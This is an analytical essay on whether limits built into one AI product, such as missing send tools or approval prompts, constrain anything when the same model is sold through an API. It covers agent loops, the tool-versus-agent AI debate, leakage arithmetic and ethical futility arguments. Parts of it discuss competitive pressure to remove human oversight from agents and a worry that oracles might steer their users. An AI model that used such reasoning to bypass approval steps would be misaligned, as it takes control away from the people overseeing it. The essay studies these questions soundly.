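# The wrapper argument against limits built into single AI products

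## Models, products and agents built on the same API

Companies that train large language models sell their own applications, such as the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, and also charge outside programmers to send requests to the same models. A company can build caution into its own application, for example by having the assistant ask before it sends an email or by leaving out the ability to send email. According to the wrapper argument (a convenient label, not an established name), this kind of caution constrains nothing, because any programmer can pay for the same model and build a program around it that sends the email without asking. Judging the argument requires knowing which piece of software does what.

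### The parts

A model is the trained AI system itself. It takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing from one request to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a blog post that builds a small agent from scratch, demonstrates this. The author types that a shirt is blue, then asks what colour the shirt is, and the model replies that it has no way to know. It answers correctly only once the author's program sends the whole conversation with every request, so a chat's memory comes from the software around the model.

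An application programming interface (API) lets outside software send requests to a company's model for a fee. A first-party product is an application that the model's own developer builds and sells, such as the Claude app, which Anthropic runs using the Claude models it trains. Anthropic starts every conversation in the app with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that encourages certain behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to that text do not apply to the API, where programmers write their own instructions.

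A wrapper is software that someone builds, through an API, around a model they did not train. Wrappers are common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most products relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and nine of the 30 let customers choose between providers. Many products can therefore use the same model, each with its own rules about what can be done without a person's approval.

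A harness is the code that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and feeds back the results. Sources differ on how much the term covers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the harness, which keeps the loop going, from the scaffold, which connects the model to particular tools and services. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one word for both, on the grounds that agents keep reassembling the scaffold while they run. Product documentation tends to use the broader meaning, as in the entry in Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

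*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test with four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of the text that reaches the model, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a hard limit or a verification step. The last condition matters to the wrapper argument because a programmer can leave it out and the program will still run, although Macedo would class it as a demo rather than a harness.

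An agent is a model that a harness runs so that it can use tools, over several steps, to pursue a goal. Willison (2025) shortens this to "tools in a loop to achieve a goal" in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals with little human intervention. It does not count today's foundation models as agents on their own. Autonomy is a related term for how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. The harness determines much of this because it runs the loop.

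### The agent loop

A tool here is a function that the harness makes available to the model, such as searching an inbox, reading a file or posting a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a five-step loop.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in ordinary language and the details the tool needs.
2. The model returns either a normal answer or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the details filled in.
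3. The harness reads the call and runs the matching code.
4. The harness sends a new request that contains the conversation so far, the tool call and the result.
5. The model returns another call or a final answer, and the harness repeats the cycle for as long as calls keep coming.

According to the documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own". Educated Guesswork illustrates this with a fake thermometer. The harness offers a tool for reading the room temperature, but the tool's code always returns 25 without measuring anything. The model calls the tool and reports that the room is at 25°C, because its only information about what happened comes from the harness.

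The same program then gets a second tool, which turns on the heat. When asked to heat the living room if it is below 40°C, the model calls the thermometer, receives 25, calls the heater and reports back. No person approves anything between the two calls because the program has no approval step. Adding a tool takes one new entry in a file, and the finished program has under 350 lines.

Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers for some tools, namely web search, web page fetching and sandboxed code execution, and caps the number of rounds. A programmer whose request hits the cap can send the conversation back and let the model continue. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. The loop ends when the model finishes its answer, refuses, or reaches a length limit or a stop signal that the programmer has chosen.

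### One email, sent two ways

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Maria that Thursday works. The assistant's harness offers the model one tool for searching past emails and another for saving a draft. The model calls the search tool, receives Maria's last message, and calls the draft tool with a recipient, a subject and a message. The application shows the draft beside a Send button. The user reads it, edits it if needed, and presses the button, which runs the application's own sending code. The model has no tool for sending email, so even if it returned the words "I have sent your reply", that text would not send anything.

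Suppose an outside programmer writes a small mail program on the same API, with a third tool, for sending email. When Maria's message arrives, the program passes it to the model and tells it to deal with scheduling. The model searches, writes much the same two sentences and calls the sending tool. The program hands the text to a mail server and returns the result, and the model reports that the reply has been sent. Nobody reads the email before Maria does. The model's part, choosing tools and writing prose, has barely changed, but the programmer has added the sending tool and left out the send button.

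Anthropic's own Gmail integration has moved most of the way between these two designs. At first it could search and read mail but not create or modify it, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. By July 2026 it could draft emails but not send them. Dash (2026) complained about this in *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*, published on the blog of Composio, a company that sells connectors between AI systems and other software, and recommended Composio's connector as the solution. Dash was advertising, so his verdict that the original was "practically useless" deserves little weight. But the workaround let users add the missing tool inside Anthropic's own application by pasting a web address into Claude's settings, without writing a harness.

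The ability to send emails arrived soon afterwards; Powerdrill, another software vendor, dates the announcement to 18 August 2026. Schoon, in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, called its earlier absence a notable omission and reported that Claude asked for approval before each email by default. Anthropic's *Gmail* now lists separate tools for creating a draft, replying and sending a message. Anthropic has since loosened the approval step. According to its *Use Google Workspace connectors*, users can switch to an Auto mode, in which Claude sends emails without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Anthropic made both changes, adding the send tool and loosening approval, in the application.

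### Where each limit sits

An application-layer restriction is a limit in one product's code or settings, not in the model or the API. The drafting assistant has several, along with limits that come with the model or the account.

| Limit on the drafting assistant | Where it sits | Does the outside program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for sending | The product's tool list | No |
| Send button or approval prompt | The product's interface | No |
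| Short sessions, or a pause for the user after each turn | The product's loop | No |
| Standing instructions in the system prompt | The product's text | No |
| Refusal to write certain things | The model's training | Yes |
| Terms of use | The API account | Yes |
| Monitoring of requests | The provider's servers | Yes |

The entries in the top half of the table vary a great deal between products on sale. Staufer and colleagues found that ordinary chat in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next message, while Perplexity's Comet browser gives users little chance to step in between assigning a task and its completion. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, which run only on OpenAI's models, also require approval by default, but a business can have them start automatically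 and work in the background without it. Products that use OpenAI's models can therefore differ in whether they require approval. Staufer and colleagues based their index on public documents and some use of demos, without experimental testing, so it records how companies describe their controls but cannot establish how well those controls work.

Refusals are different because the outside program receives them as well. The API returns a refusal as one of the reasons for the loop to stop, and the programmer has to write code for that case. A model's milder habits can also appear in outside programs. When Educated Guesswork asked for "the current temperature" without naming a room, the model sometimes made up a room and sometimes asked which one was meant. The model produced that question without any code for it in the harness, but only on some runs, so it is a poor substitute for an approval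 prompt.

Terms of use bind whoever holds the API account, and the provider can also monitor what passes through the API. Chan and colleagues note that whoever operates a model can in principle see its inputs and generally its outputs, though the operator may decline to store them for privacy reasons. Even with full access, the provider receives only each tool's description, the model's calls and whatever results the program returns, not the code behind the tool. A mail program that shows every email to a person before sending can therefore look the same to the provider as one that shows none. When a programmer runs a downloaded model on a private machine, as Educated Guesswork did, no API provider can monitor its use, and the only limit left is the model's trained behaviour.

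### Why the question arises

The dispute matters most to people who want to influence which kinds of AI arrive first. They favour differential development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three co-authors gave the idea a full academic statement in *Differential technology development* (2022). They define it as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". In practice this means delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward defences, safety technologies, and substitutes that do a similar job with less danger. They cite as a model the preferential support that low-emission technologies have received. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* that the philosopher Nick Bostrom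 had already put forward the idea in *Superintelligence*.

Some people hope to apply the principle within AI by favouring tools that assist human judgement over agents that act alone. Chan and colleagues observe that an agent with no human in the loop can take several consequential steps before anyone notices. They also observe that such an agent is less limited by its user's skill, which matters if the user means harm. A system that only informs or drafts leaves the action to a person. On this plan, the drafting assistant would be the low-risk substitute, and its makers would try to get it to users before a program that sends the drafts itself.

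The plan works only if the two technologies can be separated. *Differential technology development* requires that someone be able to foresee a technology's effects and intervene in its timing, and finds that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. Low-emission energy meets this condition fairly well, since nobody can turn a wind farm into a coal plant by changing its control software. But the drafting assistant and the sending agent share a model, so a company that trains a better model to write better drafts also improves the agent. Educated Guesswork notes that an existing agent improves as soon as its owner swaps in a smarter model. Only the layer of tools, prompts and buttons on top of the model differs, and people disagree about how much that layer can do.

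The wrapper argument is that a restriction built into a product constrains nothing while the API offers the same model without it. One rival view is that a restriction people can avoid still changes what many of them do. The other is that limits belong in the model, in the API, or in the mail servers, websites and workplaces where agents act, rather than in the product.

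## The case that a product's limits constrain nothing

Stated in full, and as strongly as its supporters could wish, the wrapper argument has four premises.

1. The developer sells the same model through an API, without the product's limits.
2. Rebuilding the features that the product leaves out is cheap.
3. Someone wants those features enough to rebuild them.
4. Whatever the product prevents reappears elsewhere.

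If all four hold, the limits constrain nothing. A company that leaves out the send button loses some customers, and machines send just as much unread email as they would have otherwise.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. On the day in November 2026 that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Willison added the model to his command-line tool, so that people could send it prompts without opening an Anthropic app. His tool is not an agent, but it shows how quickly outsiders get access. The premise fails only for models that a developer keeps inside its own products. Educated Guesswork's small agent supports premise 2, but it only reads a fake thermometer, which is some way short of an agent that people would trust with their email. Composio advertised an email connector, which suggests that people want one, as premise 3 requires.

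### Existence and quantity

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that somebody will build unrestricted agents. They do not establish how much a product's limits constrain, so it does not follow that the limits constrain nothing.

Suppose 10,000 people use the drafting assistant, and 4,000 of them would let it send mail unread if the app had that option. A programmer builds a sending agent on the same API, and 50 of the 4,000 move to it. The model was on sale, the rebuilding was cheap and somebody wanted the result. The app's limit did not prevent an unrestricted agent from being built, but 3,950 people who would have let software send their mail unread still read it first. For the limit to have constrained nothing, all 4,000 would have to move, or other people's use of such agents would have to replace the use that was prevented. Only premise 4 implies that this happens. The dispute is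 over the share of prevented use that occurs elsewhere instead, called the leakage rate here.

Supporters can defend premise 4 by pointing out that each user does not have to rebuild the product. One programmer can publish a wrapper and any number of people can install it, as happened with the open-source agent OpenClaw, so the small effort of building it comes to almost nothing per user. This is a good point about supply, but it leaves open how many people will hear about the wrapper, trust it with their mailbox and bother to switch, which can be hard even if the wrapper was easy to write.

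There are also cases in which only an agent's existence matters, because one can do the damage no matter how many people are content with the drafting assistant. An approval prompt in somebody else's mail app will not deter a criminal who wants software to break into company networks. The wrapper argument comes from a debate about this kind of case, in which one superhuman intelligence was enough to end the world. The people in that debate did not need premise 4, so they rarely argued for it.

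### The tool AI debate

An early version of the argument appears in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, a published 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, also took part in the call that opened the exchange.

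Karnofsky asked why such a system would have to act. He sketched a program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against what the user wants, and displays the best action. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In the jargon of the time, this was an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

Tallinn replied that the arrangement was unstable, because someone could connect "a trivial 'master' program" to the oracle. His example, which differs from the agent loop only in its goal, was a master program that repeatedly asks the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and presumably sends them.

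Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless they hook the car up to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Saying it is not easy denies premise 2, and saying it is not tempting denies premise 3. When Tallinn later asked him whether adding a main loop would be trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely", since a program that can only send data may achieve less than a well-funded person with a body. Both denials look weaker now that companies have put so much money into self-driving cars.

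Tallinn also suggested that rival groups, each with its own oracle, would be under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner to switch one on would probably win outright. Both men were considering a world in which a single system determines the outcome.

Karnofsky published the proposal in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, calling it "tool AI". In the relevant part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. As evidence that programmers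 can separate the two steps, he said that they nearly always do. Even Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

This is a fair description of the drafting assistant and the sending agent. It also supports the other side's second premise, because if programmers can easily replace "carry it out" with "summarise it", they can just as easily change it back.

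Karnofsky received two kinds of reply, which later writers have sometimes conflated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, argued that nobody knew how to make a question-answering AGI safe either, as Steven Byrnes recounts in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. That objection concerns dangers inside the tool, and it would stand even if nobody ever built a wrapper. Kaj Sotala, who studied AI risk, made what is essentially the wrapper argument. He was willing to suppose that a safe tool was possible, but wrote that it would not help because "somebody would soon build an agent AI anyway", and one builder would be enough. Drawing on *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposed safeguards he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, he argued that there would always be an incentive to build a system that acts without humans in the loop, since it would pursue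 its goals far more effectively, though also far more dangerously.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the question in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He sorted advanced systems into oracles, which answer questions, genies, which carry out commands, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act, and he discussed tools alongside them. Many of the problems he raised are again internal. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions or change the world to make it more predictable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises a worry about incentives that Bostrom shared with later writers. An AI helps more as people hand it more tasks, so people may be unable to resist building an agent even if they could have built a safe tool, especially when several organisations are competing. Competition could also turn one agent into many, a step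 that Sotala's remark leaves out.

### Gwern's two claims

The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the fullest case for that step in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that agents are more useful than tools, so people will prefer them. The second is that agents become more intelligent than tools, so they eventually outperform tools even at giving advice.

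The claim about usefulness rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest one increasingly determines the total time. If a person's review takes up a share *h* of that time, speeding up the other steps can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

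The same arithmetic applies to email. If the model takes ten seconds to write a reply and the user takes twenty to read it, removing the user cuts the total from thirty seconds to ten, making the process three times as fast. If a better model needs only one second and the user still takes twenty, removing her cuts the total from twenty-one seconds to one, making it twenty-one times as fast. The gain from removing the user grows as the model gets faster, which is why Gwern expects the pressure to remove her to increase as models improve.

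Errors can follow the same course as delays. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

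This gives premise 4 a mechanism. Where agents outperform tools and uncompetitive firms go out of business, a firm that keeps people in the loop will either remove them or fail, and the use that one product prevented will come back. I would not extend this far beyond trading and chess. A shopkeeper who reads her emails before sending them loses twenty seconds each time, and few of her customers will leave over it. Gwern also grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and other obstacles "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", while insisting that the pressure will remain. That concession leaves open how much of the prevented use comes back, even if some of it certainly will.

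The claim about intelligence starts from the observation that learning and reasoning involve choices. A system does better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, and when to consult a database or run software. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. As Gwern notes, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon for the gains from its experiments to outweigh the losses.

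Most of Gwern's examples of useful choices, though, are made inside the model or during its training, such as attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and the selection of training examples. The drafting assistant and the sending agent have all of these in common because they use the same model. A product's limits can take away only the outermost layer of action. If the assistant could not search old mail or run code to check a sum, its answers would get worse. Taking away its ability to send doesn't make the assistant less intelligent, since it has already written the reply. So the intelligence claim counts against products that cut the model off from information, but only weakly against those that ask before acting.

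### From GPT-3 to Codex

Events since 2020 support premises 1 and 3. In June 2020, OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside programmers through an API. Gwern later recalled that within a few weeks someone had connected it to a command line, where typed text runs programs, and tried to make it act on its own. In 2023 the open-source program AutoGPT let anyone with access to OpenAI's API do the same. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted the model repeatedly to work toward it.

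AutoGPT is harder to reconcile with premise 2. The loop was easy to write, but the first public attempts to use it mostly failed because the models of the day were poor at long tasks. An outsider could rebuild the missing features in a weekend and still not have a working agent. The later changes were largely in the models, which their developers train.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz restated the old argument in 2026 in *What is Anthropic?*, a post prompted partly by OpenAI's habit of calling its AI a mere tool. He wrote that the first thing people would do with a tool AI is turn it into an agent, because an agent is more useful. He added that where people get better results by deferring to the AI, they will change the system so that they defer. His example was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

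Codex is a good example of a tool becoming an agent, but it is a poor example of a wrapper because OpenAI built it on its own models and sells it. Anthropic likewise added email sending to Claude itself. If outside programs had already met all the demand for these features, the developers would have had little to gain by adding them. Perhaps they feared losing customers to those programs, in which case Gwern's competitive pressure was at work. Either way, the developers evidently thought their own products' features would affect what people used.

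### The planning overhang

Some people who accept that agents are coming anyway conclude that researchers should speed up work on agents, so that they arrive while they are still weak, and slow down work on tools. They argue by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it, so that the software is very powerful when it arrives. Language models that plan and forecast well, but pursue no goals of their own, could build up in the same way. The first competent goal-directed agent would be able to consult them all, and would be far more dangerous than if it had arrived while planning tools were weak.

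On this view, even some safety research backfires. Suppose a technique for understanding models raises their planning from slightly below human level to human level. People gain little, because they could already plan that well, but an agent with no other source of good plans gains a great deal.

This conclusion fits badly with its premises. An overhang can build up only if there is a delay between having a good planning tool and having an agent that uses it, and premises 1 to 3 imply that the delay is short. If someone wraps each new model within weeks, agents improve in step with tools, no overhang forms, and there is no need to speed up agent development. If wrapping is slow or difficult enough for an overhang to form, premise 2 is false, and leaving out agent features does delay agents.

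A defender could answer that the loop is easy to build but competence over long tasks is hard to achieve, as AutoGPT showed, and that this missing competence is the overhang. That would explain the delay, but it undermines the policy, since nobody can slow down tools and speed up agents when both run on the same model. The recommendation also assumes that encouragement would speed up the arrival of agents but discouragement would not delay it. Research may be easier to speed up than to stop, but the claim that "people will build them anyway" does not show this, much less that a year's delay is worthless.

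Better tools also help those defending against agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced technologies, accepts that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent. But according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his *Reframing Superintelligence*, he expects highly capable services that are not agents to help protect the world from less benevolent AI. Everitt and colleagues report his related view that automated AI research could reach superhuman ability without containing an agent, though they warn that tools might behave like an agent when combined. Drexler may be wrong about the balance between defenders and attackers, but he can consistently agree with Sotala that such an agent will exist and still think it matters what everybody else is using.

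### How far Byrnes's reply reaches

Byrnes wrote the most direct answer to Gwern's argument from competition. He marked it as low confidence, and added in 2022 that it had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He assumed, without arguing for it, that researchers could build a capable oracle that gives honest answers, and asked whether competition would make such an oracle pointless.

He gave five reasons for thinking that it would not. One, which he called a cop-out, is that superintelligent oracles might only need to last until they have made present-day thinking obsolete. The other four are more substantial. People could make up for some of what a weak oracle lacks by asking it for advice on building a stronger one. Society will have to agree at some point not to build the most dangerous systems, whatever the safe ones look like, and it might as well do so at the oracle stage.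 Turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would mean overcoming a technological barrier, whereas a rogue employee could just tell a cautious agent to stop asking permission. And a rule that AGIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is simple enough for outside auditors to have some chance of checking.

The technological barrier largely disappears once the model is on sale. Byrnes partly anticipated this when he noted that the barrier's height, and whether it exists at all, would depend on how people built the oracles and controlled access to them. He pictured an oracle that probably had no internet connection. A commercial API connects the model to any paying customer over the internet, and the text it returns can be a tool call as easily as an answer. His remark about the rogue employee now applies to every customer, who can write a program without an approval step instead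 of having to switch one off.

The drafting assistant would not have met Byrnes's standard anyway. When a commenter asked whether a Siri that could call an ambulance would count as an oracle or an agent, he said it would definitely be an agent. An assistant that searches a mailbox and saves drafts seems to be one too. His defence therefore covers systems much more restricted than the cautious products on sale today, and a company cannot use it to justify a confirmation box.

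His argument about improving a weak oracle holds up better. Improving the oracle doesn't stop anyone from building an agent, but it narrows the gap in usefulness between the two, so people have less reason to leave the restricted product. This matters for premise 4, the one his opponents most need. Another commenter objected that people who technically remain in the loop may make little difference in practice, and that organisations have strong incentives to automate their part away. For example, a user who presses Send without reading gets no benefit from having to press it.

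The arguments for an agreement and for a checkable rule also withstand the wrapper argument, but they do not support limits in a single product. A company that leaves out the send button has not made an agreement with anyone. A rule confining a model's output to a screen would have to cover the API as well as the app, since the API delivers output to other people's programs. To enforce it, a government or a developer would have to restrict who can buy access to the model or inspect what customers connect it to.

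## The case that avoidable limits still change behaviour

A company that leaves the send button out of its mail assistant cannot stop a determined programmer. Supporters of the rival view don't claim otherwise, but they argue that most users are not determined programmers. A limit that anyone can avoid still works on everyone who does not avoid it, so its effect depends on how many people that is.

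### Locks, fences and encryption

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig met a version of the wrapper argument in debates about the early internet. *Code version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) argues that software regulates people much as law does, because it determines what they can do online. Lessig expected governments and businesses to push internet users towards digital identification. Sceptics replied that people would always find ways around it, and Lessig agreed. "Locks can be picked, but that does not mean locks are useless," he wrote. He thought the sceptics were wrong to conclude that control had to be perfect to be effective. He compared internet users to cows, which a farmer can direct with a little wire fencing as long as it is always there.

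His best evidence is the US government's attempt to control encryption. Programmers called the rules silly because code crosses borders freely, and the rules did not stop them from getting encryption software online. But Netscape and IBM would not sell products that broke US regulations, so the rules held back the commercial software that would have brought encryption to everybody else.

The encryption rules are only partly comparable to a limit in a single AI product, because they applied to Netscape and IBM alike, and a customer disappointed by one could not solve the problem by switching to the other. A company that leaves out a send button usually acts alone, so another firm can advertise the missing feature, as Composio did.

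Lessig's own chapter includes a closer parallel, in which a restricted product competed with unrestricted ones and lost. The Clinton administration wanted people to adopt the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door for the government. Banning the alternatives proved too controversial, so the administration subsidised the chip in the hope of making it the cheapest option. Most people rejected it anyway because they doubted its quality, disliked the secrecy in which the government had developed it, and objected to government-directed encryption in general. Buyers may mind a missing send button less than a back door for the police, but Lessig's point about locks is not enough to predict which avoidable limits will hold.

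### The leakage formula

The dispute is easier to follow with some arithmetic. Suppose *N* people would have used the withheld autonomy if the product had offered it, and count the average amount each would have used as one unit. The company leaves the feature out. A share *m* of the *N* people move to an unrestricted agent, where each uses *k* units on average. Total use would have been *N*, and is now *Nmk*. The fall in use is therefore

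*N* − *Nmk* = *N*(1 − *mk*),

and the leakage rate, the share of the prevented use that reappears elsewhere, is *mk*.

In a hypothetical case, 200,000 people would have let the assistant send mail they hadn't read, and 15% of them move to agents that they use twice as heavily. Those 30,000 people account for as much use as 60,000 would have with the assistant. The limit has therefore prevented 140,000 users' worth of use, and the leakage rate is 0.3. The next table changes only the share who move.

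| Share who move (*m*) | Use per mover (*k*) | Leakage rate (*mk*) | Effect on total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 | Falls by 140,000 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | No change |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | Rises by 40,000 |

The wrapper argument describes only the middle row, where *mk* equals exactly 1 and the limit doesn't change the amount of unsupervised use. Below 1 the limit reduces that use, and above 1 it increases it. If only 15% of users move, each mover would have to use nearly seven times the average amount for the limit to have no effect.

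Two things could make *k* high. First, the keenest users are the most likely to leave, and they would have used the feature heavily anywhere. Second, moving itself changes what people do. Someone who installs an agent to send email may find that it can also pay bills and edit files, and hand over those jobs too.

The difference matters because keenness alone cannot make a limit backfire. If the movers do only as much as they would have done in the original product, then *mk* is their share of the use that would have happened anyway, which cannot exceed 1 and reaches 1 only if everyone who would have used the feature moves. So a critic who says that cautious products make things worse needs evidence that wrappers make people want more autonomy, not just that enthusiasts leave.

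The formula gives every unit of use the same weight, so a thousand unread replies about lunch count as much as a thousand fraudulent invoices. A limit could therefore prevent most of the use but little of the harm.

### Leakage in other fields

Climate economists use almost the same fraction, which they call the carbon leakage rate. When a country taxes carbon, some of its heavy industry may move abroad or lose sales to foreign plants. The leakage rate is the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. To use invented figures again, if a tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and causes a rise of 20 tonnes abroad, leakage is 20% and the world emits 80 tonnes less. Here *k* corresponds to how much the foreign plants emit per tonne of product compared with the domestic ones. If half the lost steel production moves to plants that emit twice as much per tonne, the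 tax doesn't reduce world emissions.

Carbon also leaks indirectly, because when one country burns less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Something similar could happen with agents if the people who leave a cautious assistant fund improvements to a wrapper, which then attracts people who would never have asked for autonomy. These newcomers are not among the original *N*, so anyone estimating leakage would have to add their use separately.

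Competition authorities ask a related question when two companies want to merge. If the price of product A goes up, some customers stop buying it. The diversion ratio from A to B is the share of those lost sales that B picks up. A high ratio means the products are close substitutes.

Using a diversion ratio to estimate *m* could badly overstate leakage, because the ratio counts only people who leave. Suppose that, of the 200,000 people in the first example, 30,000 move to unrestricted agents and another 10,000 either give up on AI assistants or choose a different cautious one. The diversion ratio to unrestricted agents is 30,000 out of 40,000, or 75%, while *m* is 15%. The ratio leaves out the 160,000 who stay, and they are most of the people on whom the limit works. A limit could therefore prevent most of the use despite a survey result that seems to support the wrapper argument, such as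 three-quarters of departing customers choosing an unrestricted agent.

Leakage and diversion both depend heavily on how easily customers can find a substitute, so a rate measured for steel or supermarkets is no guide to the rate for email agents.

### The futility thesis

The economist Albert Hirschman thought people make arguments of this kind too readily. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he sorted the usual objections to reform into three theses. Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes his definitions. The objections are that a reform worsens the problem it was meant to solve (perversity), that it fails to "make a dent" (futility), or that it is not worth doing because it endangers something people have already achieved (jeopardy).

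All three theses apply to the debate about cautious products. Futility claims that *mk* equals 1, and perversity that it is greater than 1. Jeopardy would be the complaint that a careful company loses customers to careless ones, and with them the influence that made its care worthwhile. A critic can hold the jeopardy thesis along with either of the others. But a limit with no effect cannot also make matters worse, so a critic who argues both futility and perversity against the same approval prompt has not settled on a leakage rate.

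The New York Review of Books credits Hirschman with showing that these objections are "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong". But such objections can be right, and the Clipper subsidy did fail to have much effect. The wrapper argument's resemblance to them is a good reason to ask its supporters for a number, but isn't a substitute for that number.

Hirschman also criticised reformers. Kris Yotam's wiki entry *The Rhetoric of Reaction* reproduces a passage in which he advises people to assess the risks of both acting and not acting, and to remember that the worst is not always sure to happen. A company following this advice would also count what its users lose when a routine reply waits in a drafts folder over the weekend.

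### "If I don't, someone else will"

Hirschman was writing about public reforms, but a single company can also use the wrapper argument as an excuse, saying that leaving out the send button is pointless because somebody else will supply one. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that another applicant would take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could offer the same excuse, and that few people would accept it. He also thinks the excuse is hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

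Glover separates the claim that an action makes no difference from the claim that it makes very little. The second claim often depends on what Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, calls a "size illusion". A donation that saves one life looks negligible beside a famine, though it would look important in any other setting. Likewise, the 170,000 people in the first example who stay and keep reading their emails before sending them may look like a trivial number beside everyone who uses AI, but the comparison doesn't reduce how many people they are.

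Some harms really are tiny, however, and for these Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, so a vote that does not tip the result has no effect on who wins. If a candidate's rival has 1,000 votes, the candidate loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. In a power shortage, each extra heater lengthens the blackout, though one household's heater might lengthen it by only a hundredth of a second for everybody, which is too little for anyone to notice.

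Glover argues that people should count harms too small to notice as fractions of a harm, not round them down to zero. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. The following week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits go home "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But together they have taken 100 beans from every plate, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

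The two thresholds help explain why the wrapper argument persuades people in some cases and not in others. In the tool AI debate, Sotala and others feared a single agent powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which is an absolute threshold. If someone is certain to build that agent, a cautious product elsewhere makes no difference to that risk. Unread email is more like the beans, because the errors add up. Each message that a person checks before the software sends it slightly reduces the total.

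The bean argument does not answer the scientist, whose point is that someone else would replace him. If another bandit is waiting to eat any bean left behind, leaving one feeds no villager. Glover rejects the traditional response of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. A fair description of the scientist's choice has to mention that someone equally qualified would take the job if he declined it. Once it does, asking what would happen if everyone made that choice tends to give the same answer as asking what would happen if he alone did.

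Glover puts more hope in side effects, the consequences that the "someone else will" argument leaves out. If the scientist refuses the job, he could do useful research instead, whereas the applicant who replaces him might not have cared whether his own work was useful. Refusing on principle could also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and it would let him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, adds that replacement affects more than one person, because whoever fills the vacancy leaves another one behind.

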